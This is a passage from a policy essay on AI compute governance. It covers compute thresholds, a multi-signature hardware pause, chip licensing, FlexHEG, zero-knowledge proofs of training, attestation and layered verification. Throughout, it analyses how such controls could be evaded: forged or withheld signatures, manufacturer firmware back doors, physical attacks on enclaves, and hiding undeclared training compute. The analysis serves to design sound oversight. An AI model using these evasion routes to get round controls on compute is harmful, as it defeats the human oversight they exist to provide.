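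The choice of number is more troubling, because an official who knows companies' plans can use it to spare one of them. Suppose three companies plan training runs of 3 × 10²⁶, 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ covers the first two, while one of 1.5 × 10²⁶ covers only the first. Either law would contain a single number and name no company, so a reader could not tell whether the higher threshold was chosen to spare the second company.

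Governments have written rules before that single out a country without naming it. Germany's 1902 tariff set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle that were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. It didn't mention Switzerland, but the description fitted Swiss cattle and excluded those of flatter countries.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought general laws protect freedom better than particular commands do, suggested a test for such cases in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). A distinction passes if people inside and outside the affected group would both consider it justified. A compute rule might pass, since leading AI companies have asked for limits and a small developer has little to lose from a high threshold. But a large company might also welcome expensive checks because they deter competitors. Developers just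 below the threshold are probably the most useful people to ask, because they would have to pay for the checks if they grew.

Rawls's veil of ignorance suggests choosing the threshold before anyone knows whom it will affect. This is hard to do for AI. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, a threshold at four times today's largest run would apply to somebody within about a year, and most people in the industry could guess who. Choosing a threshold without that knowledge might become even harder. Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). If that happens, any fixed threshold would need revising even sooner.

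One compromise is to let the compute threshold change but fix the method for changing it. Many governments raise income-tax brackets with inflation this way. A law could lower the threshold each year according to a published estimate of how much more efficient training had become. Legislators would then have fewer chances to aim the rule at someone, though whoever made the estimate would gain influence. This seems better than keeping the threshold fixed or letting officials change it as they choose, as long as outsiders can reproduce the estimate.

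Buterin recommends expiry dates for imperfect rules, but ending a perplexity cap suddenly could be risky. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies under such a cap could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the cap suddenly lapsed, they could use them all at once and might quickly return to roughly where they would have been without it. The delay could still have been worthwhile if people had used it to prepare. But a limit that loosens in steps would be safer than one that ends on a single day, so Buterin's idea of letting a rule fade gradually fits better here than a fixed expiry date.

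Even a fully neutral rule can be oppressive. Ronald Hamowy, who studied under Hayek, made this objection in 1961 to Hayek's case for general laws that apply equally to everyone, and it also applies to Buterin's credible neutrality. A law that forbade everyone to train any AI model would name nobody, contain no numbers to adjust and never need updating. By Buterin's rules it would be simpler and more stable than the compute threshold, yet it would put the programmer out of business along with everyone else who trains models.

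## A pause on AI hardware that needs several signatures

Hamowy worried that a rule could be neutral and still oppressive. Buterin's soft pause comes close to being such a rule, because it would stop all industrial AI chips alike. Buterin accepts this because the pause would last only a year or two, and because he doesn't want anyone to choose whose chips keep running.

In January 2025, Buterin sketched a way to pause AI hardware. All new industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that can recognise the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Once a week, each body would sign a message allowing the hardware to run for another week. The chip would check for all three signatures, and the hardware would stop if any was missing.

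The chips would stop whenever a required signature was missing, so nobody would have to find them or send them an order. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip whose owner has hidden, shielded and disconnected it. An owner who can block an order to stop still can't forge the permission the chips need to keep running. Designs of this kind therefore use a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. But the chips would also stop if a signer had only lost a key or suffered a power cut.

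Buterin thinks a cut of 90–99% would be worthwhile even if it lasted only a year, because a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He also says that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm before a crisis, but this is true only if the signatures reliably arrive every week.

### Why one message covers every chip

The weekly message would be device-independent, meaning that it would not specify a chip, owner or country. If the three bodies signed it for one data centre, every other owner could copy and use the signatures. This makes the pause all-or-nothing, which is why Buterin trusts it to prevent exemptions more than he trusts a law to do so.

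An older proposal, offline licensing, instead requires a chip to have a current licence to keep running. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence that is valid for only one chip and allows it a fixed number of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down the cycles and halts at zero unless its owner has supplied another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licences to temporary passwords.

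A regulator who found chips missing during an inspection could stop licensing just those chips. This would help against smugglers, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a think-tank working paper, recommends research into such mechanisms partly for that reason. But the same power would let a regulator switch off a critic's data centre or leave an army's running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as a general pause button, with a national regulator or treaty body setting the quotas. Most decentralists would find that much harder to accept than Buterin's version.

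The all-or-nothing property can fail if the bodies sign in secret and give the message only to one army, whose chips would then run while everyone else's stopped. To prevent this, Buterin suggests making each chip require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. He treats this as optional, but a decentralist should probably insist on it.

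The other gap is that chip owners could reuse old messages. In Petrie's off-switch design, the chip generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so old licences can't be reused. A single worldwide message can't match a different random number on every chip, so each chip would need a secure clock to stop its owner from setting the time back and reusing last week's signatures. Numbering the messages and having each chip count its own work would avoid the need for a clock, but a chip that had sat unused for a year could then run on 52 saved weekly messages during a pause. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests dealing with stockpiles by refusing new licences to owners who can't show that they have used the old ones, but that isn't possible when everyone gets the same message.

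### Who can stop the chips

If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can halt everything. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly withholding its signature, whether through error, a political dispute or a lost key. The chance of a wrongful halt is then:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

If two signatures are enough, a halt requires at least two bodies to withhold:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

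Requiring only two signatures makes a needed pause more likely to fail, although it looks far better when no pause is needed. Suppose the chips should stop, but each body has a 50% chance of signing anyway because it doubts the evidence or gives in to pressure. If all three must sign, the pause fails only if all three sign, a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. If two are enough, it fails half the time.

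| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that a needed pause fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 18.8% |

The last row uses the same assumptions with five bodies. This arrangement avoids most of the wrongful halts and still makes a needed pause fairly likely, so Buterin's scheme would probably work better with more signers, if anyone could find five suitable ones.

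These figures are for a single decision, but the bodies would have to sign every week. If the 5% chance applied anew each week, the three-of-three rule would cause a wrongful halt about every seven weeks. To keep the chance of a wrongful halt below 1% a year, each body could miss a signature only about once in 15,500 weeks, or about 300 years. The bodies could make accidental halts less likely by signing a month ahead, but then a pause might take a month to begin.

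The calculations also assume that the three bodies act independently, which is doubtful. They might depend on the same governments for money, read the same intelligence reports or store their keys in the same kind of device. If they always acted alike, every row of the table would show a 5% chance of a wrongful halt and a 50% chance that a needed pause fails. They would be most likely to act alike in an emergency, because a government that wanted its chips to keep running would put pressure on all three at once. The 12.5% figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

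Ending a pause would also take all three signatures. One body could refuse to restart the chips until the others met its demands, and the signature rule doesn't enforce Buterin's limit of a year or two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a worse possibility for a related design, in which a state might secretly learn to bypass the mechanism on its own chips and then withhold its signature, disabling everyone else's chips. Under a three-of-three rule, a state would need influence over only one body to withhold a required signature.

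### Signers, keys and manufacturers

Buterin does not say which bodies should sign or who should pick them, and his condition about military ties would still allow two of the three bodies to have such ties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of what engineers can currently build, lists the choice of signatories as an open question for every proposal of this type. Another open question is what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

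Replacing a signer would also be hard. Petrie's off-switch has the signers' public keys built permanently into the circuit. This prevents a government from substituting its own key, but the chips would still accept signatures from a body that a government had captured. If a body dissolved and its key was lost, chips that needed all three signatures would never run again. Replaceable keys would avoid both problems, but whoever approved the replacements would then have ultimate control over the chips.

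To defeat a pause, a thief would have to steal all three keys, or two under the two-of-three rule. Under Buterin's rule, destroying just one key would halt everything. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each backup could also be stolen. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does limited damage. Separate keys make sense for an ordinary off-switch, but they would ruin Buterin's scheme, because the bodies could then choose to sign only for the batch that an army had bought.

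The chip's manufacturer might be able to bypass the pause without any of these keys. Manufacturers sign their chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs when a chip starts, and the chips reject firmware without that signature. Petrie (2024) warns that anyone who obtained the manufacturer's key could make altered firmware look legitimate, and that a dishonest employee could add a back door. If firmware enforced the pause, the manufacturer could exempt a customer without asking the three bodies, and a government with power over the manufacturer could order it to.

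Petrie's off-switch is meant to be much harder to bypass because it builds the check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data, and would stop working without a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

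A manufacturer could still leave the blocks out of some chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine a random sample in detail, perhaps one device in 1,000. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, and would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000. This should work well against large-scale cheating, as long as the altered devices pass through a factory that inspectors can enter.

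Some specialists doubt that any such hardware can resist a determined government. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that whenever security researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component dedicated to protecting secrets, they had broken it. Petrie recommends the same kind of component for storing the signers' keys. His thousands of blocks are a reasonable way to protect the AI chips themselves, since breaking one block achieves very little, but the signers would still need guards and locked rooms to protect their keys.

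### Old chips and essential services

The scheme can cut compute by 90% only if chips with the device supply at least 90% of it. If every new industrial chip had the device, total compute doubled each year, and the old chips kept working, their share of compute would fall to 10% after 3.3 years and to 1% after 6.6 years.

That assumes the device is ready to install. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to meter a chip's work would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the trusted chip took as long, it would be widespread in five and a half to eight years, too late for Buterin's scenario, in which superintelligence is five years away.

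A firmware version of offline licensing would be quicker. In 2024 Petrie thought it might reach chips already in use within a year, because the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But owners would have to install the update, and those who might want to defy a pause would have the most reason not to. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of warranties or of approval to buy more chips. That would persuade most companies, but probably not a military that already had all the chips it needed.

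A pause would also stop useful services that run on the same hardware, such as software that helps hospitals read scans. Exempting hospitals would be difficult because someone would have to decide which computers qualified, and armies run hospitals too. The more harm a pause would do, the more reluctant the three bodies would be to cause one by refusing to sign, so an estimate of 50% for the chance that each signs when it shouldn't may be too low.

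A pause could instead slow the chips without stopping them. Ansari describes a version of offline licensing from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance. If a pause worked this way, everyone would keep the same small share of their computing power, and nobody would have to grant exemptions. The amounts would still be unequal, because a company with 50,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 500, while a hospital with ten would keep the equivalent of a tenth of one.

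### FlexHEG and updatable rules

A more ambitious design would let hospitals carry on while large training runs stopped. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, so it could block any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that had not passed its safety checks. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. The design would be open source so that rival governments could look for back doors.

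This precision would give more discretion to whoever writes the rules. Buterin's switch can only be on or off, whereas FlexHEG's rules could cover the size of a training run, its data, its methods and where the finished model may go. Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing could clearly guarantee neutral rules. For example, if a majority of states could change the rules, those states might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

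Their basic arrangement therefore requires all the approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign any new rule. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend it. One state could block a new restriction, but it couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. In Buterin's scheme, by contrast, disagreement stops the chips. The all-approver arrangement protects ordinary users better but is worse in an emergency, because the state least worried about AI could veto a pause. Majority extension is also risky with only three approvers, since two could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave in.

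Two optional features should appeal to decentralists. The first is a permanent set of minimum rights, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If the current rules expired, small groups of chips could still run anything, and larger groups could run work that the authorities had already approved as safe. This would probably protect the programmer with eight chips, who would have to stop work under Buterin's pause. But it would be very difficult to build, and since nobody could force owners to update the rights, any loophole might be permanent.

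The other is a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. It would reassure people who fear that officials will keep lowering a compute threshold. But the first rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers nobody had yet discovered, so a ratchet might well make the initial limits harsher.

### What engineers have built

In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had built a prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four readiness categories. Off-switches inside chips and FlexHEG were one category higher but still needed research and development. Progress has been slower than some people hoped. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years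 and then add it to existing chips.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. The H100 can check its own firmware and produce signed reports about its state, and Intel already sells processors with features that a licence unlocks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has released a demonstration of hardware that lets parties with different interests use an AI model on agreed terms. The demonstration runs on ordinary Intel processors, and the institute acknowledges that it is too slow and too open to physical attack to use as it is.

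The closest design to the switch may be Forzani's (2026) Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. It presents a device that disables or slows AI chips when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor, with no software interface that an AI could use to bypass it. But the device has a single controller and acts only when it receives an order, while Buterin's scheme needs three signers and has to work when no message arrives.

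Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling AI hardware remotely is political, because many states will refuse to give anyone that much power over their computers. More engineering would not settle who should hold that power. The obvious answer is to share it among several jurisdictions, but Ansari found that nobody had yet worked out in detail how to do this.

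## Proving how compute was used without revealing the work

Buterin's pause would stop every industrial AI chip, so nobody would need to know what each chip was being used for. A compute threshold is less drastic but requires more information, because someone has to find out how large each training run was.

Instead of letting an inspector see the data and methods, a developer could try to prove this statement: "This committed model came from this committed data and program, using fewer than N operations." To commit to a file is to publish a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but fits no other file. If W₀ stands for the model's starting weights, W₁ for its weights after one update, and so on up to the finished model after T updates, the statement amounts to two conditions:

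Wₜ₊₁ = Update(Wₜ, batch t), for every t from 0 to T − 1

T × operations per update < N

The developer has to prove that they know weights and data that satisfy both conditions and match the published fingerprints. Counting the operations is fairly easy. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below a threshold of 10²⁶. Proving that every update happened as declared is much harder.

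### From commitment to check

The developer first commits to the data, the program and the starting weights. One way to do this uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. The developer hashes small pieces of the data together with some random padding, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. The verifier receives only that string, which reveals nothing about the data but keeps the developer from changing the data unnoticed.

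During training, the developer records an execution trace, which contains every intermediate value in the calculation and is usually far larger than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the software uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters. The step fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer of the model at a time. The developer keeps the trace, and the verifier receives more fingerprints.

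The developer then proves that the trace follows the rules. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that four secret numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, add up to 10. The developer has committed to the formula 1 + 2x + y, which produces these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

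1. The developer adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that it gives 3 and 7 when x is 0 and 1, for a total of 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which 3 + 4x is 23. The developer sends the formula with x set to 5, which is 11 + y. The verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 8, for which 11 + y is 19. The developer opens the commitment at x = 5 and y = 8, where the formula does give 19, so the verifier accepts.

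A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 3 + 5x. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line and the true one will almost certainly have different values at a random x, and the developer will have to lie again to hide the difference. Real systems pick x from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For operations that are not sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

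In this simple version, the verifier learns something about the secret numbers from the lines, so real systems hide the lines behind further commitments. Cryptographers call the result zero-knowledge if someone who knew only the public statement could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange, because the verifier then can't have learned anything else from the real one. The developer can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of the earlier messages, which produces a single proof that anyone can check.

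After the final check, the verifier knows that the statement is true and whatever the statement makes public. In current systems, the public information usually includes the model's architecture, which a leading company may consider a trade secret. Hiding the architecture too would require a more complicated proof.

### What the leading systems can prove

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, an important early system for proving that training happened as declared. It extends the proof after each update, so one short proof covers the whole run, however long. They tested it on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported proofs in less than a second per update at that size, though for a different kind of network.

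Researchers have since handled models more than a thousand times larger by proving fine-tuning instead of full training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights. The system proves each part of a fine-tuning step, including how those weights change.

| System | Largest model tested | What it proves | Proving time | Data sent to the verifier | Checking time |
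|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million parameters | A training run | 15 minutes per update | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | Training updates | 5.5 minutes per update | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 13 billion | A fine-tuning step | 2–4 minutes per step | 136–233 MB of commitments | 2–4 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Not reported | A fine-tuning run | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 0.2 seconds |
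| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | A finished model's test score | 2 minutes | 17–20 MB for models of 1.1–1.5 billion | Under 0.5 seconds |

These figures come from different hardware and levels of precision, so they allow only a rough comparison. Commitments also add time, which for zkLoRA was another 3 to 9 minutes, longer than the proof itself. Checking may also be slower than the table shows. When Xia and colleagues ran the zkLoRA software, since renamed VeriLoRA, checking took 14–31% as long as proving, well above the few seconds originally reported.

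They put the overhead at about three orders of magnitude, so proving a fine-tuning step takes roughly a thousand times as long as performing it. Applied to the earlier example of 50,000 chips running for 100 days, the same chips would need:

100 days × 1,000 = 100,000 days ≈ 274 years

The developer would need 50 million chips to finish the proof in 100 days. Proving full training would probably take even more work, because full training changes all the weights, so the developer can't keep reusing one commitment to a frozen model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that proving only the small additional weights reduces the work by about a factor of ten. Without that reduction, the proof might take over 2,700 years.

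The overhead of these proofs could fall quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per token to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a prompt correctly. Xia and colleagues report that the company Attestable now proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100, or about 0.02 seconds per token. But both systems prove the use of a model, which is much simpler than training one. Even for proofs of use, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined had a commercial product, and judged that the overhead still ruled out frontier models. Today's thousandfold overhead for proofs of training would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to add only 10% to a training run.

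A developer could reach the 10% figure sooner by proving only one update in every 10,000, provided the verifier chose which ones after the developer had committed to the whole trace. The verifier then couldn't be certain that the developer hadn't cheated on the other updates.

Another difficulty is that these systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one developers perform. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round as they go, whereas the proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing systems verify a rounded version of the calculation and give no direct guarantee about the exact answer. Over a long training run, small differences might add up to a noticeably different model. The paper's own method accepts any answer within a small distance of the exact one and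 almost always rejects an answer beyond a larger distance. The work is theoretical, but it could eventually let developers prove training as they actually do it.

### Proving a score instead of a training run

Proving how well the model performs, rather than how it was trained, takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished model before an auditor chooses the test, then proves the model's score on that test without revealing its weights. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. The team estimated the proving time by timing the main operations separately on made-up inputs and adding up the results, so a complete proof would probably take somewhat longer.

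Committing to the model takes just over two minutes per billion parameters, and the developer has to do it only once. If the time kept growing in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half on one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Proofs of this kind might therefore be practical for frontier models well before proofs of training are.

Proofs of a model's test score can't enforce a compute threshold, because the score doesn't reveal how much compute the developer used. But the standard score in zkLLMPoT is loss, so the system would suit a cap on perplexity. An auditor could use fresh text for each test without seeing the model. However, the system wouldn't stop a developer from training a model to score badly, or from submitting a weak model while keeping a stronger one secret.

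### Work that nobody declared

Proofs of training have a similar gap, since they cover only the work that the developer declares. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case involving the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. A developer who picks the seed can bias the model even while following the training program. If the developer trained ten models with different seeds and declared only the best, the proof would be valid but cover only a tenth of the compute. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, but this works only for relatively simple models.

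The starting weights can hide much more compute. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then use it as the starting point for another run of the same size. Each run would stay below 10²⁶, but the final model would have taken nearly twice that. A good rule would therefore require either random starting weights or a proof of how much compute went into them. Training data has no equally simple remedy, because the committed data might include text written by a much larger undeclared model, and the fingerprint wouldn't show this.

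*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the owner shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. In the example, 50,000 chips provide 5 million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days at 40% utilisation, so an owner who accounts for 2.2 million has shown that the remaining 2.8 million are too few. If the owner could secretly reach 60% utilisation, the run would take only 1.9 million, and the owner would have to account for at least 3.1 million. The verifier must also add up the unaccounted chip-days at different sites, because a developer could spread a run across them.

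A zero-knowledge proof can't fully account for how an owner's chips were used, because it doesn't show which chips did the work or how long they took. An owner with 50,000 chips could prove a run that used 10,000 of them and claim that it used them all. Accounting for the chips requires evidence from the hardware, and finding undeclared chips requires inspectors or other outside evidence.

### Attestation by secure hardware

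Attestation can provide evidence from declared chips with far less overhead. When a machine starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier checks one report on the main processor's software and another on the AI chip. Each signature traces back to a key the manufacturer controls. The chip releases the keys for encrypted work only after the reports pass.

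To enforce a compute threshold, both sides could inspect a training program that counts its own operations. The hardware would attest that it had loaded this program, and the program would sign a message giving the total, or confirming only that it was below the threshold. The verifier would not see the data or weights. The chips would train the model normally, without turning the calculation into a proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the overhead to encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip, and to small delays in starting each task.

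That analysis also found that the H100 did not encrypt its own memory or its direct connections to other H100s. The unencrypted connections are a serious weakness for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt both, so a scheme based on attestation would work better with new hardware than with chips already in use.

Like Buterin's pause, attestation depends on the manufacturer's honesty and security, even with the newer chips. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could forge a convincing report for a chip that was running something else, and a flaw in the firmware could let the owner change the software after the hardware had measured it. Decentralists who distrust inspectors would therefore have to trust one company a great deal.

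Physical security is the weakest part. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about large models, assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company and wants to keep its records private. But under a compute limit, the person with the most reason to cheat may own the machines and have months alone with them. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that people with physical access have broken such hardware, including the latest protections from three major chipmakers. Guards and cameras would help, but they would bring back some of the intrusion that attestation is meant to avoid.

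### Repeating part of the work

An auditor can also rerun part of the training and compare the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that this was about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen's proof for a similar network. In one test, the original training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5 seconds.

Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same result, even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suppose a chip rounds to the nearest whole number after each addition. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, 0.8 rounds to 1 and the total is 1,001. An auditor needs a way to control or record this rounding, or a cheating developer could blame any mismatch on the hardware.

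The greater problem is privacy, because the auditor needs the program, the data and the weights for whatever part of the work they rerun. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but they say that would be hard to achieve.

| Route | What the verifier sees | Extra cost | Whom the verifier must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The public statement, usually including the model's architecture | About 1,000 times the original work, for fine-tuning | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | Research systems for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
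| Attestation | Signed reports on the hardware and software | Low | The manufacturer, the firmware's authors and whoever guards the machines | On sale, but vulnerable to owners with physical access |
| Recomputing a sample | The data, program and weights for that sample | About the same as the original work on that sample | The auditor, and whoever runs the computers used for the audit | Works on small models, but needs a mutually trusted data centre at frontier scale |

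For the next few years, only attestation seems to have low enough overhead to cover a whole frontier run. Auditors could check the attestations by rerunning random parts of the training. This combination is much less private than a zero-knowledge proof and requires more trust, but decentralists who insisted on a complete proof of training would in effect be rejecting verification at frontier scale for now. The programmer with eight chips would need none of these methods, because eight chips are too few to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

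### When the cryptography itself fails

All these methods need cryptography, if only to sign reports or prevent changes to the record that an auditor will check. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

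The companies told the US government first and have restricted access to the findings. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Withholding the methods is reasonable while others make the same change, but it leaves designers of verification schemes unsure which older algorithms are still safe.

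The new weaknesses may well affect the proof systems. Both zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT use elliptic curves and depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Many of the older algorithms that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace also use elliptic curves. The announcement does not establish that the weaknesses concern elliptic curves, but a careful designer would plan for that possibility. Anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could make one commitment fit two different models. Old proofs would become doubtful too, because a developer might have known about the flaw before anyone announced it.

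Forged signatures would be just as damaging. A cheating developer could invent attestation reports, and an army could ignore Buterin's pause by forging the weekly messages that keep chips running. Chips with Petrie's off-switch have permanent keys, so no software update could repair them if the signature algorithm failed.

Switching to a newer algorithm once may not be enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no working product. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because people are already replacing their algorithms and can test the new ones before relying on them. He also allowed that, in a worse case, AI might undermine all the hard problems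 that cryptographers use.

Proofs and signatures have a better chance of surviving than some other uses of cryptography, because cryptographers can build both from hash functions. Hash-based proofs might not even need more computation. When Xia and colleagues tested one block of a language model, a hash-based version took a third less time to produce a proof and about 60% less time to check it, although the proof was seven times as large. The two versions also used different number systems, which may explain part of the difference. The team found no hash-based system that could handle a complete large language model.

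Chips should therefore be able to change signature algorithms, but if a chip accepts a new algorithm whenever it receives a valid signature under the old one, anyone who breaks the old algorithm can install their own replacement. A safer design would require signatures under two unrelated algorithms from the start, so that one could fail without letting anyone forge an approval. All the signers would have to approve a replacement, and the chip should let them change the algorithm without also letting them change the limit the chip enforces.

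## Verification by parties who do not trust one another

Attestation is fast enough for frontier training, but rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip manufacturer. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would suspect the other of tampering with its own chips and would worry that the other's monitoring devices were there to spy. Competing companies have a milder version of this problem. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

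Parties who do not trust one another can collect several kinds of evidence, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six kinds, which it calls layers. It covers only organisations that use thousands of AI chips for months.

### Six layers of evidence

Half of the verification layers rely on devices. Security features inside AI chips can provide evidence of what the chips have run. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, show roughly how hard the chips are working. If the meters record twice the electricity that the declared work should need, the operator has probably failed to declare some of the work.

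The other layers depend on people. A large project is hard to keep secret, so a verifier can interview staff, encourage them to report violations, or rely on intelligence agencies to find violations. The table also lists what a decentralist would want to know about each layer.

| Layer | What it observes | New hardware | Who builds or runs it | Who reads the results | What an outsider could audit |
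|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code, data and models | Probably, since current chips may be too easy to hack | The chipmaker | The verifier, ideally as a pass or fail | The design, if the chipmaker publishes it |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Yes, and the strongest versions need redesigned parts beside the chips | Both sides, to an agreed design | Software in a facility that both sides guard | The design and sample devices |
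| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Yes, but it can be added to existing chips | Both sides, to an agreed design | The verifier | The design, and perhaps the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | No | The verifier, with the employer's cooperation | The verifier | Very little |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | No | The verifier | The verifier | Very little |
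| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | No | Governments | The government that collected it | Nothing |

The verification methods that governments could use soonest are the ones that outsiders can check least. Devices take years to develop, but anyone can examine an open design. A decentralist has good reason to want the devices finished before an agreement starts, because otherwise the agreement will depend on interviews and spies.

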